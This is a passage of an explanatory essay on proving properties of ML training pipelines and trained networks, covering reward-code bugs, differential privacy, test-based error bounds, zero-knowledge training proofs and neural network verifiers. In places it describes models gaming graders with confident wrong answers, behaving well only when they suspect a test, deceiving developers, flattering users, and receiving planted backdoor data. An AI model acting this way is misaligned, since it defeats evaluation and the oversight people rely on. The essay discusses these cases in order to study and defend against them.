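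Determinism makes mistakes much easier to find, because engineers can repeat a run exactly, and any difference between repeated runs means something is broken. A deterministic program can still be wrong, though, like the faulty program for averaging gradients, which returns 3 every time.

### Faulty chips

Every theorem about training code assumes that the processors work, and in a cluster with thousands of GPUs some don't. A faulty chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Flipping one bit of the 32-bit floating-point number 1 can change it to 1.0000001, −1 or infinity, depending on which bit flips.

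*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from a large training cluster. Many of the faults appeared only as the chips aged, so testing new hardware wouldn't have caught them. The faults also depended on the data, so a GPU could pass general stress tests and then fail on particular training inputs. The usual benchmarks missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Error-correcting memory didn't help because the errors arose in the circuits that do the calculations.

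ByteDance, where several of the researchers work, now looks for defective GPUs by replaying the exact workload and data that led to a failure. The company had dealt with 40 incidents this way by the time of the paper. The method is most useful when training is deterministic, because any difference in the replay then suggests a hardware fault.

Engineers can instead make training tolerate errors by limiting how large values can become. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a study published by Amazon, found that suitable limits reduce the damage. These limits can't prevent errors that produce "not a number", the value computers use for undefined results, and they may make training worse on healthy chips.

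A manufacturer can prove that a chip's design is correct, but the proof does not cover a particular chip that has worn out. Checks during training are therefore useful for hardware even when the design has been proved correct.

### Checking the run instead of proving the code

The software layers can also be checked at run time. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which monitors a training run for violations of invariants. Unlike seL4's invariants, which are proved, these are rules that held in runs of good example programs, so they may be wrong or incomplete. For BLOOM, the useful rule is that copies of the same layer on different GPUs have the same weights.

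TrainCheck finds such rules in four steps:

1. It records function calls and changes to the model and optimiser in example programs, such as PyTorch's official tutorials.
2. It fills in general templates to produce possible rules, such as "a call to the optimiser changes the weights".
3. It keeps the rules that fit the recordings and works out when each applies. The rule about copies, for example, applies only to layers that the framework hasn't divided between GPUs.
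4. It checks these rules while a new program trains, and reports any violation along with the relevant part of the record.

Jiang and colleagues found that rules about training can be exact if they concern the right level of detail, although they had expected to need rules about probabilities because training is random. For example, the copies of a layer should be identical at every step, even though nobody can say what the loss should be at step 2,000.

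Recording everything would be far too slow. One standard way of tracing a Python program made training 200 to 550 times slower. TrainCheck instead adds its own code to selected functions and stores a short fingerprint of each array. Even a difference of 0.00000001 in one weight changes the fingerprint.

To test it, the team recreated 20 real silent errors. TrainCheck detected 18, all within one training step of the fault taking effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in 10 of those cases and came close in the other eight. In the team's reproduction of the BLOOM bug, the faulty code first ran in the second step and TrainCheck caught it in the third. Methods that monitor loss and accuracy detected only two of the 20, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries.

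These results are impressive for a method that doesn't require anyone to write a specification or a proof. But the 20 errors aren't a random sample, and TrainCheck can catch only errors that break a rule it has learned. It missed one bug that made training stop too early and another that corrupted saved models, because it didn't record the variables involved. It would probably also miss the faulty average of averages, because the copies would all match, the optimiser would change the weights, and nothing in the run would look unusual. Catching that bug requires someone to state what the average should be.

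### Faults that laboratories disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The error that gave reward code access to Claude's reasoning is a good test of what a specification could do. Anthropic traces the 8% of episodes affected to training tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning also reached reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models.

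The specification that would have caught this is short. For every task t, answer a, and pair of reasoning texts c and c′,

reward(t, c, a) = reward(t, c′, a)

The requirement that reward not depend on a model's reasoning compares two runs, as seL4's confidentiality theorem does, and treats the reasoning as the secret. If the runs differ only in their reasoning, they must receive the same reward. HACL* suggests a way to enforce this with little effort. If the reasoning has its own data type that reward code isn't allowed to read, a type checker will reject any training task whose reward code uses the reasoning.

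Redwood Research proposes a test based on the same idea, in which only the reasoning in recorded episodes is changed to see whether the reward changes. If rewards vary randomly, the test has to look for differences larger than the usual variation. Redwood guesses that many groups were writing training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure the reasoning didn't affect the reward in any of them. It estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching the error would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Checking the same equation would have caught OpenAI's errors of this kind.

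The equation doesn't stop every influence that training has on the reasoning. Redwood suspects that Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the answer itself, which the reward is supposed to depend on. Anthropic also made a deliberate exception by training on some earlier models' transcripts that had passed through filters with access to the reasoning. This doesn't violate the equation because a filter isn't reward code. Banning every influence would be too strict, since reinforcement learning is meant to encourage reasoning that leads to good answers. Someone therefore has to decide which influences to allow before anyone can prove that the code prevents the rest. Redwood attributes a similar exposure in the earlier model Claude Opus 4 to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it.

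Other reward faults are harder to specify. Anthropic tested its monitoring for reward hacks, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly. The monitoring detected about 90% of them, but it didn't reliably detect one in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepts it. For an arithmetic problem, the specification could be "give a reward only if the answer is correct", and a proof about the grading code might be easy. But when a network does the grading, a proof about the surrounding code can show only that the right text reaches the grader and that its score comes back unchanged.

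Faults can also arise in serving, which means running the finished network for users. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a compiler for Google's TPU chips had interfered with how Claude chose its next word. The network gives every candidate word a score, and the program picks those with the highest scores. The compiler ran some of these steps at higher precision than others, so different steps could rank different candidates highest, and the program sometimes dropped the best one. A fast, approximate search for the top candidates also returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes.

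A suitable specification is that no candidate left out of the list scores higher than one included. A proof over the real numbers would miss the disagreement about precision, because the steps would agree if precision were unlimited. But a small checker could compare the list with the scores each time the program runs. It would need only one pass through the scores and, like CompCert's check of its register allocator, would not depend on how the search works. For an approximate search, engineers would first have to decide how far from the best a candidate may be.

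## When does a proof about training say something about the trained network?

A proof that an optimiser is correct guarantees that every step changed the weights by the stated formula. It doesn't guarantee that the trained network will behave well, because its behaviour also depends on the data, the loss and chance. OpenAI's summariser learned to copy whole sentences even though, as far as anyone knows, its training code worked as intended. A proof that thousands of machines together compute what one machine would doesn't guarantee good behaviour either.

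*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that whoever picks the random seed can bias the model while running the training algorithm correctly. For example, a bank could correctly train a thousand loan models with different seeds and use the one that suits it.

However, some guarantees about the training process carry over to the weights. The best-developed example is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training record can affect the result.

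### Limiting what one record can change

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. More exactly, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[training on D gives an outcome in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives an outcome in S] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. ε limits how much they can differ between D and D′, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, and a model trained without Alice's record has a 1% chance of reciting her phone number. A model trained with the record then has at most about a 2.7% chance, because e^ε is about 2.718. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the chance is at least about 0.37%.

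The usual way to achieve this is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. Each step works like this:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to every coordinate, and use the result to update the weights.

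Clipping ensures that one record can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. For a single weight, with a shift of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5, a result of 5 is only about 1.2 times as likely with the record as without it. A result of 50 is about seven times as likely, but it is about ten standard deviations from the mean and almost never occurs. With Gaussian noise this ratio has no upper limit, so δ can't be zero.

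The guarantee weakens with every training step because the ε values of the steps add up, though more refined accounting gives a smaller total. But nothing anyone does with the finished weights can weaken it further, provided they don't consult the record again. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) call this post-processing immunity in *Differential Privacy*.

The argument uses only the clipping and the noise, so it holds whatever the network learns. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (Sato, 2026) proves a version in which almost any function can replace the gradient, so the argument holds even if the gradient code is wrong. If OpenAI had used DP-SGD in its 2019 experiment, the run with the flipped sign would have been just as private as a correct one, and the model would still have learned to write sexually explicit text.

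Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, from scratch. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, the probability of an outcome could rise from 1% to 7.4%, which is a fairly loose limit. The model did better in practice. When Google prompted it with 50-token extracts from about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. All the non-private Gemma models had sometimes done so. However, training with DP-SGD reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier, and it scored 11% on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, against 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size.

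The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated copies count as separate records. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For a group of k records, the factor grows to e^(kε), so with ε = 2, seven copies give e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The guarantee then rules out almost nothing, because it allows a probability to rise from one in a million to near certainty.

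### Privacy proofs and the code that runs

The theorem applies to real code only if it clips and adds noise exactly as the proof assumes. Noise generators are a known weak point because most use floating-point numbers, and rounding leaves gaps between the possible results. If some result can occur with Alice's record but never without it, an attacker who sees that result knows her record was in the data.

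SampCert, a library written in Lean, avoids this problem by drawing its random noise as whole numbers with exact arithmetic. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 12,000 lines of proof that the noise follows the right distributions and gives the stated privacy. Amazon Web Services uses the noise generators in its privacy products. It has not deployed SampCert's verified database queries, which would be much harder to fit into its existing, highly optimised database. Firefox and Linux took single components from HACL* for similar reasons. SampCert's proofs depend on a small amount of trusted code. One way of running the library needs 57 lines of C++, and Amazon's version relies on a translation into Python.

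SampCert doesn't cover floating-point noise, so its guarantees don't extend to DP-SGD as it normally runs on GPUs. Sato's proof covers a training algorithm, but it assumes real-number arithmetic, and its bound on the privacy loss is loose. The algorithm also adds noise separately for each record in the batch, so it adds none when the batch is empty, whereas standard DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, even to an empty one. Sato reports a counterexample to a well-known lemma behind the tighter bounds, but it depends on the empty batch having no noise, so it doesn't apply to standard DP-SGD.

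Published training code has failed to provide the privacy its developers claimed. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) attacked a variant of DP-SGD whose developers claimed 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21, far better than any rival. The researchers trained 100,000 models with one mislabelled image added to the training data and 100,000 without it, then tried to tell from each model's loss on that image which group it belonged to. If the claim were true, correct detections could outnumber false alarms by a factor of at most about e^0.21, or 1.23. The attack flagged 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and 174 of those that hadn't, a factor of 28. Even with a generous allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79.

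The cause was an average in the wrong place. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) writes out this kind of mistake as two formulas, where B is the batch size and g is one record's gradient:

- intended: (1/B) · (sum of clip(g)) + noise
- actual: (sum of clip(g/B)) + noise

With C = 1 and the experiment's batch size of 4,096, a record can move the intended result by at most 1/4,096, so a little noise hides its effect. The code instead clipped after dividing, which let a record move the result by up to 1, but it still added only the noise meant for 1/4,096. Correcting this required much more noise, which made the model significantly less accurate.

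An attempted proof would have failed at the claim that one record changes the result by at most 1/4,096. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest a one-line test that the faulty code fails. They estimate that an audit with 1,000 models, taking about eight GPU-hours, would have refuted the privacy claim with 99% confidence. But such audits can't confirm a guarantee, because some other record might leak more than the one the auditors chose.

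A more widespread problem is in the theorem, not the code. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that many published proofs cover the noisy sum of gradients, but the algorithms then divide that sum by the actual or expected batch size. Dividing by a fixed public number would be harmless, by post-processing immunity, but both of these sizes depend on whether Alice's record is in the data. An extra record makes the divisor slightly larger, which makes the noise slightly smaller. An attacker who knows all the other records can detect this change because the noise in each of the network's many weights gives another measurement of it.

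Wang and colleagues audited four published methods, three of them built on Meta's Opacus library, and found more leakage than the usual guarantee allows. They used small datasets because thoroughly auditing large ones takes too many resources, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in a model like VaultGemma. A proof assistant would have accepted the published theorem, which is about a slightly different calculation.

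### Error bounds from held-out tests

Differential privacy says nothing about whether a model's answers are right. Statistics can help with that if someone can judge each answer. Suppose a developer sets aside n test cases, drawn independently from the same source as the inputs that users will send, and keeps them out of training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, then gives, for any positive t,

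Pr[true error rate ≥ measured error rate + t] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

For 99% confidence, the right-hand side should be 0.01, so t = √(ln 100 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases, t is about 0.015, so a model that fails 3% of the tests has a true error rate of at most about 4.5%. This bound doesn't depend on the network's size or how it was trained.

Choosing between models weakens the bound. If a developer tests 1,000 checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) on the same cases and keeps the best, its score may be due to luck. To be 99% sure that no checkpoint's bound fails, the developer has to allow each bound only a 0.001% chance of failure. Then t = √(ln 100,000 / 20,000), or about 2.4 percentage points. This assumes the checkpoints existed before anyone saw the results. If developers use the scores to steer further training, they need fresh test cases or a more complicated bound.

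The same reasoning shows why a low error on the training data proves little. Training can pick any setting of the weights, so every setting counts as a candidate. A network the size of OpenAI's in 2019, with 774 million weights of 16 bits each, has 2 to the power of 12.4 billion settings. This method would need about 430 billion independent examples to bring t down to 10 percentage points.

Mathematicians have sharper bounds, some of which now have machine-checked proofs. Bagnall and Stewart's MLCert (2019) used Rocq to verify guarantees about the true error. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) covers one of the simplest learners, which only compares a number with a threshold. Sonoda's *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) proves a more general bound, which depends on how easily a class of models can fit random noise,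 and applies it to linear models. For *AI4SLT* (2026), Zhang, Lee and Liu designed the proofs for a large library of such theorems, and AI agents filled in the steps. The work exposed assumptions that standard textbooks leave unstated.

A proof assistant can't check the assumption that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model gets 1% of English questions wrong and 50% of Welsh ones, and 1% of the test questions are in Welsh. Its overall error rate is about 1.5%, and the bound puts the true rate below about 3%. If a fifth of users' questions are later in Welsh, the error rate rises to 10.8%. The theorem still holds, but only for the original mix of questions. People who look for inputs that make the model fail can shift the mix much further.

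A model that can recognise tests breaks the assumption even if users' requests don't change. It might behave well whenever something in the input suggests a test, and badly otherwise. Its 10,000 good answers would then give a bound on its error rate only for inputs that look like tests, and another million tests of the same kind wouldn't give one for other inputs.

Rare failures are a problem even when every assumption holds. If a model passes all 10,000 tests, the best upper bound on its failure rate p at 99% confidence comes from solving (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.01, which gives about 0.046%. At a million requests a day, a model with that failure rate would fail about 460 times.

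One of the assumptions is about the training pipeline, so a proof about code could establish it. Changing only the test cases must not change the trained weights. This is a condition on two runs, like the requirement that reward not depend on a model's reasoning.

### Cryptographic proofs of a training run

People outside a company can't inspect its pipeline, but cryptography can let them check some claims about it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights or the data without revealing them. The developer then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the committed material is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, as *ZKBoost* (2026) defines it, the statement is that a particular algorithm produced this model from this dataset. An honest developer can always produce a proof that passes verification, but there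 is practically no chance of producing one for a false statement.

Many of these systems turn the calculation into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the developer's result is wrong, its polynomial differs from the correct one, and a check at a single random point will almost certainly reveal this. With about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, the chance of missing the error is at most about d in 2²⁵⁴. This makes the proof quick to check, although producing it is slow.

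Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, proves complete training steps for an image network. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, work with language models, but only with a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, don't prove the training at all, only the finished model's score on data that an auditor chooses. They also list the costs of earlier systems, including Confidential-DPproof, which proves that a run followed DP-SGD:

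| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | one full training step | 10 million | about 15 minutes |
| Confidential-DPproof | a private training run | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| zkLoRA | one LoRA step on one example | 3–13 billion | about 5–13 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | a score on 512 tokens | 1.1–13 billion | about 41–131 seconds, plus a one-off commitment |

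At Kaizen's speed, the 100,000 steps of VaultGemma's training would take almost three years to prove. VaultGemma also has about 100 times as many weights as Kaizen's network, and its batches were more than 30,000 times as large. Proving fine-tuning is closer to practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step for a system that also proves that the data met a declared policy. At that speed, a run of 10,000 steps would take about two days to prove, and a laptop could check the final proof in a fifth of a second.

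A proof of training shows how the weights were produced. It can be valid even if the declared data contains a backdoor, because it only shows that the developer trained on that data correctly. It also doesn't prevent the bank from trying a thousand seeds to get the model it wants, unless somebody else picks the seed. Tan and colleagues instead prove that the trained model is close to the best possible one for its data. Their method works only for convex problems, in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best overall, so it doesn't apply to training a neural network, which is not a convex problem.

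zkLLMPoT also proves something about the result, and the order of events is important. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test data, and the developer proves the score. The weights can't depend on tests that didn't exist when the developer fixed them, so the protocol enforces one of the conditions for Hoeffding's bound. Proving 10,000 test cases of 512 tokens each would take a single GPU five to seven days for a model with a little over a billion weights. That estimate is rough, because Liang and colleagues added up measurements of separate operations and did not time complete proofs.

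The proof also concerns a version of the weights rounded to whole numbers, and users would need further evidence that the company is serving them the same model. How informative the score is depends on its formula. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies a number that tends to be low for models that do well on new data, but explicitly doesn't prove this connection.

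### Which alignment properties could take these forms?

Differential privacy could limit poisoning, in which somebody plants training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. Suppose everything from one contributor counts as a single record and ε = 1. If the behaviour has a 0.1% chance of appearing without a contributor's data, adding that data can raise the chance to at most about 0.27%. For ten contributors working together, the guarantee allows an increase of up to e¹⁰ times, about 22,000, so it is of little use against a coordinated attack. The limit also applies to useful data, so a handful of examples showing how to refuse a dangerous request would have as little influence as a handful of poisoned ones.

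Developers can also rule out an influence completely (ε = 0 and δ = 0), for example with a rule that reward must not depend on a model's reasoning.

Statistical bounds suit behaviour that someone can grade case by case on inputs that resemble real use, such as giving wrong medical doses or refusing harmless requests. If the graders are unreliable, the bound applies only to their verdicts. OpenAI's researchers often disagreed about which text was happiest, so a bound on "happiness" would mostly depend on who did the grading.

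Proofs of training are well suited to checking promises about how a company made its model, such as a promise to fine-tune only on approved data. A regulator could check such a promise without seeing the data.

None of this rules out the failure that worries many alignment researchers most, a model that deceives its developers when it could get away with it. A correct training run could produce such a model, and the deception needn't come from any single record or forbidden influence. Tests can't measure how often the model deceives if it behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Ruling out deception would require a proof about the weights themselves.

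## Can a trained network itself be proved to behave as intended?

Researchers can already prove exact properties of small and medium-sized networks. A typical theorem has the form "for every input in this range, the output lies in that range". Proving in this way that a language model is honest is harder, both because the model is enormous and because nobody has written down exactly what "honest" means.

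### Bounding every output at once

Here is a network with two inputs. ReLU, a standard step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

- h = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2)
- g = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- y = h − 0.5·g

Suppose x1 can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and x2 anything from −0.1 to 0.1, and the task is to prove that y is always positive. Interval arithmetic covers all the inputs at once by working out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

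1. x1 − 2·x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and at most 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3. Both limits are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and h lies between 0.7 and 1.3.
2. In the same way, x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does g.
3. y is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.5 · 1.2 = 0.1 and at most 1.3 − 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.9.

This proves that y is positive, but the bounds are looser than necessary. Since ReLU changes nothing here, y equals 0.5·x1 − 2.5·x2, which ranges only from 0.2 to 0.8. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.1 because it combines the lowest h with the highest g. These can't occur together, since the lowest h needs x1 = 0.9 and the highest g needs x1 = 1.1.

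The lost precision compounds with depth. Leaving out ReLU for simplicity, suppose a and b lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes p = a + b and q = a − b, and the next recovers a as (p + q)/2 and b as (p − q)/2. Interval arithmetic puts p and q between −2 and 2, then gives the same bounds for the recovered a and b, which is twice their true range. After ten such pairs of layers, the bounds are −1,024 and 1,024, although a and b still lie between −1 and 1.

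Better tools keep formulas instead of ranges. In the small network, tracking how h and g depend on x1 and x2 gives the exact minimum of 0.2. When a ReLU's input z may be positive or negative, no single straight line describes the function, so the tool encloses it between two lines. If z lies between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least s·z, for any slope s from 0 to 1. The leading tools adjust these slopes by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as they can.

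### Splitting into cases

If x2 can range from −0.15 to 0.15, y is still always positive, with a true minimum of 0.075. But interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.025, which proves nothing. Splitting the inputs at x1 = 1 solves the problem:

- For x1 from 0.9 to 1, h is at least 0.6 and g at most 1.15, so y is at least 0.025.
- For x1 from 1 to 1.1, h is at least 0.7 and g at most 1.25, so y is at least 0.075.

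Researchers call this method branch and bound. The tool computes a bound and, if it is inconclusive, splits the problem and computes a bound for each part. It can also split on a ReLU, with one case where the input z is positive and ReLU(z) is z, and another where z isn't positive and ReLU(z) is 0. Once every ReLU is fixed to one case, the network is a linear formula and the tool can find its exact minimum.

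A method is complete if, with enough time, it will always find either a proof or an input that breaks the property. This can take very long, because 50 unsettled ReLUs allow up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a thousand trillion. In practice, a good bound often proves the property for a huge group of cases at once, so much of the research goes into finding better bounds.

### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools, which faced 3,373 cases in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of the benchmarks:

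| Network | Weights | Property | Time limit per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | the simulated drone is stable | about 27 seconds on average |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | rewordings of a sentence get the same label | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | the advice obeys ten rules | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 100 seconds |
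| Larger image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | the same | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | the same, for one pixel up to the whole image | 20 minutes on average |

The collision-avoidance networks show how far the tools have come. When researchers first checked them, some cases took days and others never finished.

The 94% partly reflects the choice of problems, since the competitors propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count in the main track. The largest network is also a poor guide to the tools' general ability, because a proof is much easier when only one pixel can change. Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder to verify, so the vision-transformer benchmark uses models cut to two or three layers, with one standard component replaced. These models label only about 60% of images correctly.

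Developers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), networks that suit interval arithmetic exist in principle for a very wide range of tasks, but constructing them is likely to take exponential effort. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained networks on small photographs using practical methods. One network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% stayed correct under any change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tool proved this stronger property for 35.5%.

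Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers, partly because of a last-minute bug, and the winner gave one. A false proof is harder to notice than a false counterexample, because it is discovered only if somebody finds an input that breaks the property. Some benchmarks therefore contain hidden counterexamples. The organisers hope to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, much as CompCert checks the output of its register allocator.

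Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 cases, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Branch and bound does not use whatever algorithm a network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that algorithm in the weights. If they understood it, they might be able to prove properties of the network with much less computation.

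In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that tiny transformers of about 8,300 weights behave as intended. Each model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest. They trained 151 of these models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The models learned a simple method of attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 43 gets about 40 times as much as 40. The largest number is harder to pick out when the others are close to it. If the inputs are 20, 19, 19 and 19, the 20 gets only about 53% of the attention.

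There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them is a perfectly valid proof of its accuracy, but a long one. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixtures of them. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation, but they guarantee less:

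| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of the same problem that made interval arithmetic imprecise. If a proof bounds two terms separately, the two bounds can be based on different values of the same input. Gross and colleagues reduced this imprecision by moving most of the shared part from one term to the other before bounding them.

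Gross and colleagues couldn't remove a related problem, which they call compounding structureless errors. The relevant part of the network is a product of several matrices. The rule "attend to larger numbers" accounts for nearly all of that product, with a component about 620 times as large as the next one. The remainder looks like noise and does little harm in practice. But a proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, which makes the error bound orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out, which would be a serious problem for networks with many layers.

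Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to combine two shuffles of five objects into one. There are only 120 shuffles and 14,400 pairs, so trying every pair is easy. A program that used their explanation of the networks ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Other researchers had published two conflicting explanations of such networks, and neither was enough to prove a useful bound on accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way of judging explanations, which so far seems to be the main practical use of such proofs.

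Nothing comparable exists for a full-sized language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so a proof can't check each one, and nobody has an explanation complete enough to make checking them unnecessary. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) write that existing checks on language models rely mainly on probing and testing. They translate transformers into weighted automata, an older mathematical model for which verification methods exist. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines the two approaches, using network verifiers to find parts of a network that provably account for a behaviour across a continuous range of inputs.

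Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, describes another route in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated system analyzes a network that has learned to add, writes Python code that does the same, and proves in the verification language Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the code, so the safe course is to run the code instead of the network. This works for addition, but nobody knows how to write most of what a language model does as a readable program.

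### What would remain if proof were free?

Imagine a machine that could instantly settle any exact statement about any network. It would remove the obstacle of scale completely, and developers could ask it many useful questions:

- For every pair of ten-digit numbers, is the model's most likely answer their product?
- Does changing only the applicant's name ever change the model's decision on a loan?
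- For every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, is the chance that the model prints this password below one in a billion?

(The last question has to be about a chance, because a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero.)

The machine could not settle whether the model is honest, because honesty has no exact definition yet. Defining it as "never writes anything false" would require a formal description of all the relevant facts, and would forbid fiction and innocent mistakes. "Never asserts what it believes to be false" is closer, but requires defining belief in terms of the network's internal numbers. Developers could train a second network to read beliefs from those numbers, and the machine could prove that the model never contradicts the reading. But if the second network had actually learned to detect what people expect to hear, the theorem would hold for a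 model that flatters people, whatever it believes.

Harmlessness is also hard to prove because harm happens outside the network. The same weights can give two readers the same sentence about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and one reader may use it to avoid the gas while the other uses it to make some.

The image benchmarks avoid having to define "cat" mathematically by relying on a human label. A person labels one picture, and the theorem guarantees that the network gives the same label to every picture within a tiny distance of it. A similar property for honesty would be that rewording a question doesn't change the model's answer, but a model that lies consistently would also satisfy it.

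The closest thing in the competition to a formal safety property for language comes from safeNLP, a benchmark that tests a sentence classifier. One of the classifier's tasks is to recognise when somebody is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The benchmark's developers take such a question and generate rewordings, some with a language model. Another network turns each version into a point with 30 coordinates, and the developers find the smallest box that contains all these points. The tools then try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

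In two dimensions, rewordings at (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6) would give a box from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first dimension and from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second. A rewording that nobody generated might fall outside the box, at (0.5, 0.4), and the theorem wouldn't cover it. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning. The proof doesn't cover the network that produces the 30 numbers. Even after recognising the question, the chatbot must still answer it truthfully.

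Developers could instead use a learned reward model as the specification, requiring that the output never score below some limit. But OpenAI's 2019 model learned to produce gibberish that its reward model scored highly, and that gibberish would have met such a specification.

Effortless proof would still help people write specifications, as failed proofs helped the seL4 team correct theirs. Researchers could propose a definition of honesty, ask the machine for behaviour that meets it, and look for examples they would call dishonest, though they would have to recognise those examples themselves.

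### Guarantees about the model's effects

Some researchers have proposed writing the specification for the machines that a powerful AI might misuse, rather than for the network itself. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that such machines, including those that make DNA to order, should come with proofs of safe behaviour. They expect AI to do much of the work of finding the proofs.

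*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, gives a more general framework with three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification.

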